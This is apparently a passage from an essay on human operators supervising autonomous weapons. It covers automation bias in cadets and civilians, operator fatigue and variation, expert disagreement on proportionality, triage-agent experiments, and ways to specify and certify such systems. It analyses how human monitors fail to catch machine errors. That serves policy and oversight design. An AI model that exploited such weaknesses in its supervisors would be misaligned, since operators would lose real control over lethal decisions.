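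A soldier who follows half as many wrong recommendations is a much better fail-safe, but it isn't clear why the cadets did better. They knew more about AI, and they identified 77% of the practice aeroplanes correctly, against 52% for the public. Yet neither AI knowledge nor practice scores predicted who followed wrong advice once Kahn and colleagues accounted for whether each person was a cadet or a civilian. The researchers suspect that the cadets' military education helps, including what they learn about making decisions with AI, but accept that they can't prove it. West Point also selects its students, so the cadets may have been unusually careful before they arrived. And the public had taken the survey three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools.

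The cadets also gave more weight than the public to how well tested and trained their adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of cases when they were told that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, and in 4.6% when they were told that this was still under way. The public switched in 11.7% and 11.4% of cases respectively. Whether the adviser was a person or an AI made hardly any difference to the cadets. An army would want operators to treat a robot this way, provided that what the army tells them about the testing is true.

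These results may not hold for soldiers in the field. The cadets were volunteers, 236 of the 529 their course director invited, and the reward was a small bonus in their marks. They worked at a computer and were in no danger. On average, each cadet received wrong advice from the AI in an easier trial only about once, so the study can't show whether a few cadets made most of the mistakes. Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with non-commissioned officers, other services and officers in the middle or late part of their careers. Those groups differ from cadets in age and experience, and many robot operators will come from them.

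### Refusing sound advice

Disuse can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. An operator who thinks only about resisting automation bias might make the same mistake.

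Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets rejected correct advice from the AI about as often as the public did, in 44.4% of trials compared with 45.1%. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from following bad advice doesn't make them more willing to accept good advice.

That conclusion is doubtful, because a cadet who keeps a right answer when the AI agrees with it isn't refusing advice. The paper describes filtering for trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the 44.4% is again a share of 516 trials, almost the number of all easier trials with AI advice. That share is 229 trials, out of roughly 258 in which the AI was right. If all 229 were refusals, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong in at least 89% of the trials in which the AI was right, which is hard to believe of people who got 77% right in practice. So most of the supposed refusals were probably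 agreements. Kahn and colleagues do acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

Douer and Meyer's experiment with the defective items provides better evidence of disuse, because participants relied too little on an accurate classifier. But they had no military training, so the results can't show whether training would have helped.

Trust also seems to depend on the kind of question. *Overtrust* in a robot was easy to produce when people were asked which symbol had been on a photograph. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions with an ethical dilemma, participants often questioned whether a robot adviser could understand morality at all. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Some would use the robot for information but not for advice, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons,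 such as that fewer people would die. These are participants' own accounts, and the robot may have influenced them more than they realised.

An operator can therefore be too trusting and too distrustful of the same machine. The operator might accept without question that an object is a rifle, and then dismiss a sound warning that the attack would be disproportionate because it comes from a computer. A single questionnaire about "trust in AI" would miss this. (Operators may also disagree about what is lawful or right when they all trust the robot equally.)

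### The same operator on another day

Differences between people are easier to study than changes within one person, because researchers need only one session with each participant. The evidence on changes is therefore more indirect, but it suggests several reasons an operator who passed a test in the morning might fail it that night.

Boredom can make operators less attentive. The 2010 review by Chen and colleagues warns that supervising a machine that makes all the decisions becomes a vigilance task, in which a person has to stay alert for something that rarely happens. This can make people complacent. An operator who sees a wrong proposal every three weeks may have less reason to keep looking than one who sees a wrong proposal every ten minutes.

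Growing familiarity can have a similar effect. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more errors of automation bias with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A better robot may therefore have a worse supervisor. With some invented figures:

| | Older robot | Improved robot |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that are wrong in normal conditions | 10% | 1% |
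| Wrong proposals that the operator misses | 50% | 80% |
| Wrong attacks per 100 proposals in normal conditions | 5 | 0.8 |
| Wrong attacks per 100 proposals if an enemy makes 30% of them wrong | 15 | 24 |

In normal conditions, the improvement easily outweighs the operator's complacency. But the operator is there partly for occasions when an enemy finds a way to deceive the robot, and on those occasions complacency makes the results worse than they were before the improvement.

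Operators can also lose skills they no longer use. In an experiment by Manzey and others, which Chen and colleagues describe in the same review, people managed a simulated system with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. The aid improved their performance, but about half of them followed it when it gave a wrong diagnosis. Those with the highest level of automation also did worse when they returned to manual work. The experimenters recommended a medium level of automation wherever people need to keep their manual skills. Similarly, an operator of the ground robot who has let the software find every target for six months may be worse at judging a picture without it.

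Time pressure makes even experienced people less accurate. The same review describes a study by Mosier and others in which airline pilots in a hurry relied on the most conspicuous information instead of using all that was available. The most conspicuous thing on the ground robot's screen is likely to be the outline around the supposed weapon.

In *Risks and Robots*, Olsthoorn and Royakkers cite reports of stress among the crews of Predator drones over Iraq and Afghanistan, including physical and emotional fatigue and tensions in their private lives. One operator described spending twelve hours at war, then driving home and talking to his children about their homework twenty minutes after setting off. Distance protects crews from enemy fire, but they still watch the people they kill, and may see a war crime on the screen that they can't prevent.

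There is some evidence that such states affect how soldiers treat civilians. In a survey for the US Army in 2006, troops who were angry or anxious, had handled human remains, or had seen a member of their unit become a casualty were more likely to report mistreating non-combatants. The survey relied on self-reports and didn't concern robot operators. It also can't separate the effect of anger from the effect of the fighting that caused it. But its results make it risky to assume that an operator's judgement the day after an ambush will match what testers measured at the training centre.

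One proposal is to reduce drone crews' stress by showing them more abstract images of the battlefield. Olsthoorn and Royakkers object that this would dehumanise the people shown. It would also remove the picture operators need to check the robot's label.

They also argue that monitoring may change operators' sense of responsibility. People who believe they have little influence over events are more likely to go along with unethical or harmful decisions. An operator who has pressed abort several times, always too late to stop the gun from firing, might soon come to believe this and then try less hard on the one occasion when there is enough time to abort.

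War adds other changes that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Hepworth and colleagues mention injuries, bad weather, impaired senses and the death of a team leader. None of this measures how much a given operator's performance falls between the first and eighth hours of a shift. An army that relies on an operator to stop wrong attacks needs that figure, and can get it only by testing the same people repeatedly, including when they are tired.

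### What training can change

The cadets' results are the best evidence that an army can reduce automation bias, though we don't know which part of their education helped, if any did. Knowledge of AI alone looks like a weak remedy. It didn't predict who followed wrong advice in the cadet study, and in the earlier survey moderate knowledge was associated with more switching.

Practice at the task itself looks more promising, since people who were good at recognising aeroplanes relied less on the AI. But practice may make operators reject right advice as well as wrong advice. The formula for disagreements also suggests teaching each operator how often their particular robot is right, compared with them, in each kind of situation. An operator who knows that the robot is better at detecting vehicles in the dark, but worse at telling tripods from rifles, can defer to it in the first case and insist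 on a closer look in the second. People can't learn this from experience without feedback on who was right, which the participants in the drone simulation didn't get.

Changing the procedure may help where training doesn't. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making operators think before they see the robot's recommendation, or showing it only if they ask. Such measures reduced excessive trust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. The drone simulation gives some reason for doubt, because its participants had also recorded their own answer before the robot gave its answer, and most of them still abandoned it. But they had seen the decisive picture for only 650 milliseconds. Operators who can look at the picture again may benefit more from a pause.

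Differences in spatial ability and attentional control may be harder to reduce through training, which also can't eliminate fatigue or compensate for bad orders. Kahn and colleagues warn that standard procedures may instruct people to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants. If the rule is to approve every target the software scores above 90, a sceptical operator will approve the same attacks as a credulous one.

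## What if operators disagree about what is right?

An operator who approves an attack on a surveyor because the screen displays "rifle" has made a mistake that a better picture would reveal. But operators can also differ without making a mistake, since two competent and conscientious commanders can agree on every fact about a strike and still disagree about whether to order it.

Van Diggelen and colleagues retell a case from an American colonel who fought in Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting at soldiers from the roof of a small block of flats, and nobody knows whether there are families inside. The soldiers can destroy the building with artillery or an air strike, which endangers any residents; move in and target the fighters directly, which endangers the soldiers; or withdraw, which leaves the place to the enemy.

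The law gives commanders a rule of proportionality for such cases. Provost and Wijenayake (2024), in *Collateral kids*, state it as a ban on attacks whose expected harm to civilians and civilian objects is excessive in relation to the anticipated concrete and direct military advantage. But the rule doesn't specify how many deaths a given advantage can justify, and deaths and advantage have no common unit. One could write the judgement as

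greatest acceptable number of civilian deaths = k × military value

where k is the number of deaths someone would accept for each unit of military value. No treaty fixes k or defines the unit.

### How far apart are the experts?

Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel studied this judgement in an experiment with 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. They reported it in *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (2019), which the European Journal of International Law later published as *Unreliable protection* (2020).

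Everyone read about two wartime operations, an attack on the enemy's main headquarters and an attack on a relatively small air base. The descriptions made clear that no less deadly way of achieving the same advantage existed. Participants who considered the target legitimate could then permit the attack only if it endangered no civilians, permit it at almost any cost in civilian lives, name the largest acceptable number of deaths, or decline to answer. These are the answers of those who named a number:

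| | Headquarters: median | Headquarters: middle half of answers | Air base: median | Air base: middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50 to 500 | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30 to 200 | 50 | 20 to 100 |
| Public | 47.5 | 10 to 100 | 40 | 12 to 100 |

At least a quarter of these officers would forbid a strike on the headquarters that would probably kill 40 civilians, because their limit was 30 or lower, and at least half would permit it. Whether the strike goes ahead may therefore depend on who is in command.

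The experts understood the rule. They chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did, and on average academics and officers accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, as the rule requires. But they could still disagree about how many deaths to accept for each target. If one person uses the same k in the formula for both targets, k cancels out when we divide one limit by the other, so the ratio depends only on how much more valuable the headquarters is. Two officers can therefore agree on that ratio while one accepts seven times as many deaths as the other.

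Statman and colleagues looked for an explanation within each group. Lawyers, philosophers and other academics gave similar answers, as did officers with and without combat experience. Nationality mattered more, since the level of agreement among Americans differed considerably from that among non-Americans. According to *Study Reveals*, the Israel Democracy Institute's summary of the research, Israeli officers were also less tolerant of civilian casualties than American officers.

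Participants judged written scenarios without the intelligence, legal advice and discussion that real commanders have, which might bring their judgments closer together. We also can't tell from the numbers whether two officers disagreed about k or about how valuable the headquarters was. More information could settle a disagreement about the headquarters' value, but not one about k. Even so, the gaps are too wide for an engineer to treat proportionality as a quantity that experts already know how to calculate.

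In a later article, *In Bello Proportionality*, the researchers conclude that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. They suggest approaching the rule through virtue ethics, which starts from a person's character. Amichai Cohen, a lawyer at the Israel Democracy Institute, would rather examine how an army decides to attack and how it investigates civilian harm afterwards. Either approach makes it harder to leave the judgement to a robot, because a robot has no character and there may be no deliberation behind its decision that anyone could examine.

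### Sharing contested decisions with a machine

Doctors face a similar problem when they have more patients than beds and their guidelines don't settle who should get the last one. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, had seven healthcare professionals do triage in a simulated pandemic, sending each patient to intensive care, to a ward or home. Untreated patients deteriorated while they waited. After a round of 16 patients alone, the participants worked with a software agent in three ways:

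- the agent gave advice and the person made every decision;
- the agent divided the patients between itself and the person, who could change the division;
- the agent made every decision while the person watched and couldn't intervene.

When the agent made decisions itself, it followed values that the person had stated in a questionnaire. Each patient started with 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average ones or 1 for mild ones. The questionnaire asked whether to give priority by age, profession, gender and family situation. Each stated preference added 0.25 points if the patient fitted it and subtracted 0.25 if not. The agent assigned patients with at least 2.5 points to intensive care and sent those with fewer than 1.5 home.

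A 45-year-old nurse with children and average symptoms scores 3 if the doctor favours women, parents, medical staff and people under 60, and she goes to intensive care if a bed is available. If the doctor has the opposite preferences, she scores 1 and goes home. Few doctors would hold either set of views, but the example shows how much the answers to a short questionnaire can affect a patient's care.

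The way the agents handled ties is just as important. When two patients had equal scores for the last bed, the agent that shared the work with a person referred both patients to that person. The fully autonomous agent gave the bed to whichever patient came first. First come, first served is a defensible principle, but the questionnaire had no question about whether the doctors accepted it.

All seven participants felt strongly responsible for the patients when the agent only advised them. Their average rating was about 4.6 out of 5, compared with about 4.2 when they shared the patients with the agent. When the agent decided everything, they were uncomfortable and didn't feel responsible for its decisions. Some recognised their own values in what it did, but none felt that filling in the questionnaire had given them control. One participant understood the agent's reasoning and still didn't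 always agree with it.

Sharing the work made it faster but harder to follow, because the person could no longer use any bed the agent had filled. Several participants felt they had to watch the agent's patients as well as their own. Because of time pressure, they also rarely read the agent's explanations, though they considered them useful afterwards. One said of the autonomous version, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients".

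Many participants took the agent's disagreement as a sign that they should change their own decision. One reasoned that "all those other doctors probably know best", but the advice came from the choices of ten people who weren't medical experts.

A study of seven people can't show which arrangement produces better decisions, and everyone tried the three arrangements in the same order, so practice and tiredness may have influenced their opinions. Van der Waa and colleagues also give inconsistent counts of how many participants preferred the advisory version, though it was clearly the favourite. *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* reports a similar result from a larger experiment, in which 72 people worked with an agent in simulated firefighting. Their moral trust in the agent and their control over it were higher when it was less autonomous.

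### Can a machine copy a commander's judgement?

DARPA's In the Moment programme addresses decisions on which trusted experts disagree. These decisions have no agreed right answer to score an algorithm against, so researchers measure attributes of human decision-makers and try to align algorithms with those attributes. The programme has concentrated on medical triage, not on choosing targets.

This could make an algorithm's values more explicit. But it works only if researchers choose attributes that influence decisions, measure them accurately in a person, and show that the algorithm then decides as that person would in new cases, not just in those used for the measurement.

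A separate experiment by Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) shows how the measurement can fail. They gave a version of the triage task to 21 people without medical training and again asked about age, gender, profession and marital status. They then scored each decision +1 if it fitted the person's stated values, −1 if it conflicted with them and 0 if it was unrelated. When participants worked alone, the average was −0.02, so their stated values apparently did not guide their decisions.

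The averages also did not differ significantly from zero when participants worked with the agent, even when an agent programmed with their values made all the decisions (an average of −0.14). Severe symptoms and a lack of beds may have mattered more than the stated values, or the score may not have captured those values. Van den Bosch and colleagues mainly blame their questionnaire, whose abstract questions didn't evoke the emotions of a real choice. A commander's answers in a quiet office may be an equally poor guide to what they would decide under fire.

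Even with a perfect measurement, an army would still have to choose whose judgement to copy. It could copy its most respected commander, but a commander can be respected for tactics and still have the wrong k. It could instead copy the average officer, but the result would depend on whether it used the median or the mean. For the headquarters, the officers' median limit was 50 deaths, but a few gave such large numbers that the mean was 11,448. The sample also wouldn't include the civilians near the target, who are the people most affected.

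Copying can also reproduce prejudice. The thesis *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* reports an experiment in which people did triage with the help of a biased agent that gave no explanations, and they didn't correct for its bias. An army therefore can't assume that an operator will correct flaws in the original commander's judgement.

Suppose one commander has tuned the ground robot to accept some risk to bystanders when it proposes attacks on military vehicles, and a stricter commander then takes over. The robot still tracks the first commander's reasons. If the second commander doesn't know about the setting, they don't control this part of the robot's behaviour, even though they have full authority over the robot. They can take control by inspecting the setting and either keeping or changing it. The first commander may also need to review the setting after a week, because people's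 priorities change with the situation and a profile records only the priorities they had at the time of measurement.

### Would one rule protect civilians better?

Disagreement between operators is an argument for building the same limit on civilian deaths into every machine. If one officer accepts 30 deaths and another 200, the risk to civilians depends on who is in command, and a built-in limit would end that. The limit would be the same whether the commander was angry or calm. Lawyers could debate it before the war, and engineers could test whether the robot stays within it. Van den Bosch and colleagues found that participants working alone followed the triage guidelines less often than those who were advised by an agent or divided the patients with it, so some standardised help can make people more consistent.

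This is a good argument for limits, but a uniform limit can still be wrong. If the army sets the limit at 200 civilian deaths and the defensible figure is 30, every robot will permit too many deaths, and no cautious officer can compensate. A fixed number would also have to apply to headquarters of very different value. If the robot estimates that value, the contested judgement has only moved to another part of the software. An enemy that discovers the number can protect its headquarters by keeping slightly more civilians than that around it. Van Diggelen and colleagues point out that enemies already use human shields to turn an army's moral standards against it.

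Following a rule in every case can also defeat its purpose. Many triage participants noticed that if they gave every severely ill patient an intensive-care bed, as the guidelines required, there would be none left for sicker people who came later. They sent some of the fitter patients to a ward instead, and so complied better with the guidelines for the group as a whole. The agent working alone complied less well than the teams in which people made or shared the decisions, and fewer of its patients survived. The agent was very simple, so this result doesn't rule out a machine that could plan ahead.

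It is better to treat the uniform rule as an upper limit. A senior authority sets the greatest harm that any robot of this kind may risk and publicly takes responsibility for that limit. Commanders can be stricter but not more permissive. This prevents the most dangerous differences between commanders while leaving them free to spare lives that the rule would let them take. Holding fire may still endanger soldiers or other civilians, and commanders will still disagree, but only about how much mercy to show within the limit.

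### What the makers have to show

Some contested judgements are hidden in settings that look purely technical. Suppose the ground robot proposes an attack whenever its software is at least 90% sure that a person is armed, and that the software's confidence is accurate. If wrongly attacking an unarmed person is r times as bad as letting an armed one go, attacking is the better choice only when the probability p that the person is armed satisfies

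p ≥ r / (1 + r)

A threshold of 90% implies that killing an unarmed person is nine times as bad as missing an armed one, and a threshold of 99% implies that it is 99 times as bad. A programmer who picks 90% because it gives good results on a test set has also made that moral judgment, perhaps without noticing. An operator who approves each attack may catch some of the errors, but the threshold still determines which people the operator has to judge.

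The robot must not settle such questions silently. Its makers should therefore list every setting that trades one value against another, including limits on expected civilian harm, rules for breaking ties and the order in which the robot presents targets. For each one, they have to show that the robot either refers the question to a person who has time to answer it or applies a setting that an authorised person has chosen. The settings also have to meet these requirements:

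- **Commanders can see and understand them.** "Proposes no attack if it expects to harm more than two bystanders" is clear, whereas "risk weight 0.4" is not. The display should keep the robot's estimate of harm separate from the limit, so that a commander who objects knows whether the objection is to the facts or to the values.
- **A named person with the proper authority chooses them.** A contractor's programmer doesn't have that authority, and an operator shouldn't be able to exceed the ceiling.
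- **They don't pass unnoticed to the next commander.** The robot should make no proposals under the new command until that commander has confirmed or changed them.

In *Meaningful Human Command: Advance Control Directives*, the philosopher Kate Devitt proposes "advance control directives", which could help with authorisation. They are modelled on the directives in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Accountable people would specify what an autonomous system may do, after consulting experts and working with the system in training and simulation. They would not face the time pressure that kept the triage participants from reading explanations. After an incident, lawyers could check what these people had authorised.

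For each change, that check requires a record of the old and new settings, who made the change, when and why. The robot should also store the settings in force with every proposal it makes. The record should also include software updates, even when the settings stay the same. For example, if the threshold stays at 90% but a retrained classifier gives a man with a tripod a score of 92% instead of 85%, the robot will now propose to attack him.

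## How should differences between operators change the requirements?

A requirement such as "the operator stops at least 90% of the robot's wrong proposals" is incomplete until its author says which operator. The easiest choice is the average one. Suppose the ground robot takes part in 1,000 engagements and proposes a wrong target in 20 of them. Two very different groups of operators would satisfy the requirement on average:

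| | Wrong proposals stopped | Wrong attacks per 1,000 engagements |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform group: every operator | 90% | 2 |
| Mixed group: the stronger 80% of operators | 98% | 0.4 |
| Mixed group: the weaker 20% of operators | 58% | 8.4 |

The mixed group's average is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58%, or 90%. But people in an area with a weak operator on duty face 21 times as many wrong attacks as people in an area with a strong one. In a month with two wrong proposals, the chance of letting at least one through is 4% for a strong operator and 66% for a weak one.

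An army could reply that it makes two wrong attacks per 1,000 engagements with either group, so the total harm is the same. This is true only if weak operators get no more than their share of the work. If they handle half of the engagements, perhaps because junior soldiers get the night shifts, the rate rises from 2 to 4.4 per 1,000. A commander sending one robot, with one operator, into one street also needs to know that operator's error rate rather than the total. A commander who expects two wrong attacks per 1,000 engagements and gets eight couldn't foresee what the robot would do, so the tracing condition fails.

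An average also gives the makers a poor target, because they can keep it up by helping operators who are already good. In the mixed group, the weak fifth of the operators account for 84% of the wrong attacks that get through. A crowded new display might help the strong operators stop 100% of wrong attacks but lower the weak operators' rate to 50%. The average would still be 90%, but a weak operator would now let through ten wrong attacks.

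The same operator can also perform well when rested and poorly late in a shift, so a requirement has to cover the weakest operators and the times when any operator performs worst.

### Four ways to write the requirement

| Approach | Possible wording for the ground robot |
|---|---|
| Design for the weakest qualified operator | Anyone who has passed the course stops at least 90% of wrong proposals |
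| Set an entry standard | Only people who stop at least 90% in a qualifying test may operate the robot |
| Let the robot adapt | The robot waits longer before firing when the operator is tired |
| Remove the function | The robot can't attack people in a street |

Designing for the weakest qualified operator puts most of the work on the makers. They have to test the robot with people who are bad at supervising it, rather than with volunteers or their own engineers, and improve it until those people succeed. To cut a weak operator's wrong attacks from 8.4 to 2, they could raise the share of wrong proposals the operator stops from 58% to 90%, for instance by providing a clearer picture or more time to stop an attack. Or they could reduce the robot's wrong proposals from 20 to about 4.8, of which the operator would still fail to stop 42%, or about 2, though operators may then become less watchful.

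In an army with thousands of operators, someone will be worse than the worst person in the trial. Nobody can verify a requirement about every operator, so the requirement has to cover a large share of them instead, such as 95%. Designing for slow operators also has a military disadvantage, because a robot that waits 20 seconds for them makes quick ones wait too. Hepworth and colleagues find it paradoxical to pursue autonomous systems and then limit their capacity in order to satisfy demands for human control. This objection is weak if the limits make the robot usable by the soldiers an army has, but the limits still give the army a reason to look for better operators.

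To set an entry standard for operators, the makers have to devise a qualifying test and show that it predicts how people perform with the robot. Rank or years of service can't replace this test. *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) describes an experiment in which officers trained in defending ships against aircraft judged how threatening incoming aircraft were in six 18-minute scenarios. The officers ignored how common each kind of threat was and how reliable their sources were. The order in which information arrived influenced them strongly, and they recalled more of the evidence that supported their conclusions. Experienced officers had the same biases as novices.

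Even a good test makes mistakes. Suppose a test passes 95% of strong operators and 30% of weak ones. If 100 trained soldiers include 80 strong operators and 20 weak ones, 76 strong and 6 weak operators would pass. Wrong attacks would fall from 2 to about 1 per 1,000 engagements, but the army couldn't use 18 soldiers it had already trained, and each weak operator who passed would still allow 8.4 wrong attacks per 1,000 engagements.

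An entry standard for operators puts most of the burden on the armed force, which has to recruit suitable people, retest them after long absences and software updates, and always have one of them on duty. If the last qualified operator is wounded, the unit has to park a working robot, even if an unqualified soldier is there to operate it. Makers who rely on the standard therefore depend on a lieutenant to follow it under fire. They could lock the gun for anyone without a current qualification, but the army will probably ask for an emergency override, and someone will then have to decide who may use it.

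Adapting the system to each operator might avoid turning people away. Van Diggelen and colleagues consider it key to human control that people and machines divide tasks properly and can change the division when necessary. A control station could measure how quickly the operator answers and where they look, and lengthen the robot's wait from 12 to 20 seconds when it detects fatigue. The makers would have to show that the station detects fatigue reliably in different people, that the operator can control the robot in each mode, and that switching between modes causes no new errors.

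Adaptation makes the robot less predictable to the person who supervises it, because its behaviour depends not only on the scene and the settings, which the operator can inspect, but also on its estimate of the operator's state. If an operator who has had 20 seconds all night drinks a coffee and answers a few messages briskly, the robot may then allow only 12 seconds to save the surveyor. The robot and the operator can also influence each other. If the operator relaxes because the robot is waiting, the robot may take the slower answers as a sign of more fatigue and wait longer still. A commander who wants to forecast the robot's behaviour at four in the morning also has to forecast how tired the operator will be.

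A robot that took over more decisions as its operator became overloaded would be worse, because it would have the most freedom when supervision was weakest. Makers can reduce these problems by designing the robot to adapt only by restricting what it can do, to have two or three modes, to announce every change, and never to change modes while an attack is pending.

A human supervisor could do some of the adapting instead. Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns in the decisions they accept. This could identify someone who has approved everything for months, but it's a slow way to find weak operators. Over 100 engagements with two wrong proposals, a strong operator would refuse about two and a weak one about one, and that difference could easily be luck.

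If even rested, well-trained operators with a single robot can't stop enough of its mistakes, the makers should remove the function. The ground robot could still patrol, send pictures, and attack vehicles outside towns. The makers must not leave the function in a hidden setting that a unit can switch back on.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* proposes that states decide which functions to restrict by agreeing on "if-then" rules. In these rules, the weapon's mission, its location and the way it works determine how much control people must have. For example, approving the weapon's proposals may be enough if people have already chosen and mapped the targets. The conditions don't include who operates the weapon, because training has its own section in the paper's outline of a treaty. It would make sense to add the operator as a condition. A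 rule could let operators who meet a stated standard approve the robot's proposals, and require everyone else to select the targets themselves.

Makers can also remove too many functions. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) would prohibit weapons with a human out of the loop but allow, under restrictive conditions, some that a person only supervises. A ship's crew can't check each shot its missile-defence gun fires, but without the gun they may die. So before removing a function because nobody can supervise it live, makers should ask whether anyone could control it through limits set beforehand.

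For the ground robot, it is probably best to set an entry standard for operators and design for the weakest people who meet it. The makers then don't have to design for everyone in uniform, and the design still protects civilians when the test fails to detect a weak operator.

### What the specification must state

The American directive requires autonomous weapons to be "readily understandable to trained operators", as Nathan Wood (2026) notes in *Autonomous and AI-enabled Systems*. An afternoon and six months could both count as training, however. An operator specification has to be more definite. With invented values, it might contain:

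| Item | Example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator population | Infantry corporals and sergeants who have passed the qualifying test | The makers test their own engineers |
| Training hours | 40 hours on this robot, and 8 more every six months | The army shortens the course |
| Shift length | Four hours, with no other duties | Testers stop before anyone is tired |
| Number of robots | Three on patrol, but only one with an attack pending | A unit adds robots until the operator can't keep up |
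| Share of operators who must succeed | 95% of operators each stop at least 90% of wrong proposals in time | Strong operators make up for weak ones |

The last item needs both of its percentages, one of people and one of proposals. The mixed group fails this requirement even though it stops 90% of wrong proposals on average, because only 80% of its operators reach 90%. The item also needs a minimum for the remaining 5%, who could otherwise let through all 20 wrong attacks. The army could withdraw anyone who stops fewer than 80% of wrong proposals in a test. Since an operator could stop every mistake by refusing everything, the specification should also say how many lawful attacks an operator must approve.

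The limits on shift length and on the number of robots per operator depend on each other. If 95% of operators succeed with one robot for four hours, perhaps only 70% would with three robots for eight. A short-staffed unit therefore can't justify doubling the shift by halving the number of robots per operator, unless someone has tested that combination.

The army has to settle most of this before the makers design the robot, because sergeants with a week's training need a different display than specialists do. *Towards Responsible Autonomy* (Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal, 2019), a study for the Dutch defence ministry, recommends involving end users from the design and testing stages, so that operators, supervisors and commanders can trace, understand and predict the system's decisions. It also calls for guidelines on working with allies who use such systems. If allied soldiers who borrow the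 ground robot trained differently, the test results for the specified population don't apply to them, even if they are excellent operators.

A specification can also help decide who should answer for a mistake. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, argue that accountability has a clear basis when people can prove that they met their reasonable obligations of control at the critical stage. If an operator misses the tripod in the second hour of a four-hour shift, an inquiry should examine the operator's conduct and the evidence that the task was manageable. The inquiry should instead begin with whoever kept the operator on duty if the mistake happens in the ninth hour.

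### Are people too variable to be a safeguard?

Heller thinks that people make poor safeguards however carefully an army selects them, and that for compliance with the law of war, "humans are the problem, not the solution". According to research he cites, operators can trust a machine too much even if they are experts, work in a team, or have been warned to check its decisions. They also can't know when an attack will come. They can stay alert all the time, which is exhausting, or wait until the weapon picks a target and then suddenly have to concentrate hard, which makes errors very likely. Faster weapons and swarms would make both options harder.

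Some of this is too pessimistic. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public did, so overtrust seems to differ between groups, whatever the reason. But Heller is right that an operator can have control in name only.

If the army removes the operator, all 20 wrong proposals in the example become attacks. The weak operator lets through 8.4 of them and the strong one 0.4. An operator who can only refuse proposals can't add a wrong attack, however biased or tired they are, so variation between operators alone is no reason to remove them.

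Operators can also cause harm. They delay lawful attacks and refuse some of them, which can lead to the deaths of soldiers the robot is there to protect. Their presence may also reassure a commander enough to send the robot into a street it would otherwise have avoided. If operators can select targets as well as refuse them, their bad judgement can cause additional wrong attacks. Heller's objection is therefore strong for a gun that has seconds to stop a missile, but much weaker for a ground robot that can wait.

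### Certifying the weapon instead of supervising it

Heller's alternative comes from Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she proposes "meaningful human certification" in place of meaningful human control. She thinks people control offensive weapons best by deciding in advance what to attack and under what conditions, rather than by deciding under time pressure.

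One of her examples is from 1994, when American F-15 pilots mistook two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but another controller on the same aircraft, who was talking to the fighters, didn't know this. One investigation found 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

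Cummings wants certification in two layers. First, senior people certify that a target is legitimate and state the conditions under which it stays legitimate. Then the makers and the armed forces must prove through rigorous testing that the weapon can identify and attack that target better than people could in similar circumstances, and that it is secure against hacking. She thinks Tomahawk missiles already meet this standard for buildings and other well-mapped, stationary targets. For moving or unexpected targets, a weapon would have to be significantly better than people at recognising them, responding to events and following the rules of engagement.

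In 2019, she considered computer vision far too unreliable for this and thought people had to keep control over such attacks for the time being. But if a weapon ever passed, she would consider the armed forces obliged to use it. She would also end American manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

Her proposal has advantages. It puts the burden of proof on the people who make and buy the weapon, and engineers can improve a classifier more easily than an army can improve the performance of its most tired operator. Heller adds that people who program and activate a weapon before a battle have more time to think, and feel less fear and anger, than people who supervise it during the battle.

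But advance decisions can go badly wrong too, as another of Cummings's examples shows. In 1999, an American satellite-guided bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse, but the coordinates were wrong, partly because of faulty maps, and the reviewers didn't notice. Certifying the bomb wouldn't have saved the journalists, because people had given it the wrong coordinates. Moving the decision to an earlier stage also replaces differences between operators with differences between commanders, who disagree widely about how much harm to civilians is acceptable.

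"Better than people" is also an incomplete standard. Suppose soldiers without a robot would attack 30 wrong targets in 1,000 engagements. The ground robot alone would pass Cummings's test with 20 wrong attacks, but with an average operator it would make only two. A fair test would compare the robot alone with the robot under the operators in its specification, including the drawbacks of their delays. Cummings also acknowledges that nobody knows how to show in advance that a system which relies on probabilistic reasoning will outperform people at a complex, dangerous task.

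### Who answers for a certified weapon?

Cummings expects certification to make accountability clearer, because one person approves the target and another certifies the weapon. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, a reply to Heller, Schwarz and Renic (2025) doubt that decisions made beforehand involve enough human judgement. They ask whether programming a system whose specific actions nobody can know exactly is the same as deciding to kill at the moment it happens.

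Wood argues that people can remain responsible for a weapon they can no longer influence. He imagines a smart thermostat that he can set only in the morning and that then adjusts his office to how warm he feels. One day he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, which harms a visiting colleague with a medical condition. The thermostat had no information about the colleague, but Wood knew about the visit and should have taken it into account when he set the thermostat. He thinks commanders can likewise control a weapon by limiting its use and its targets, so that it extends their will.

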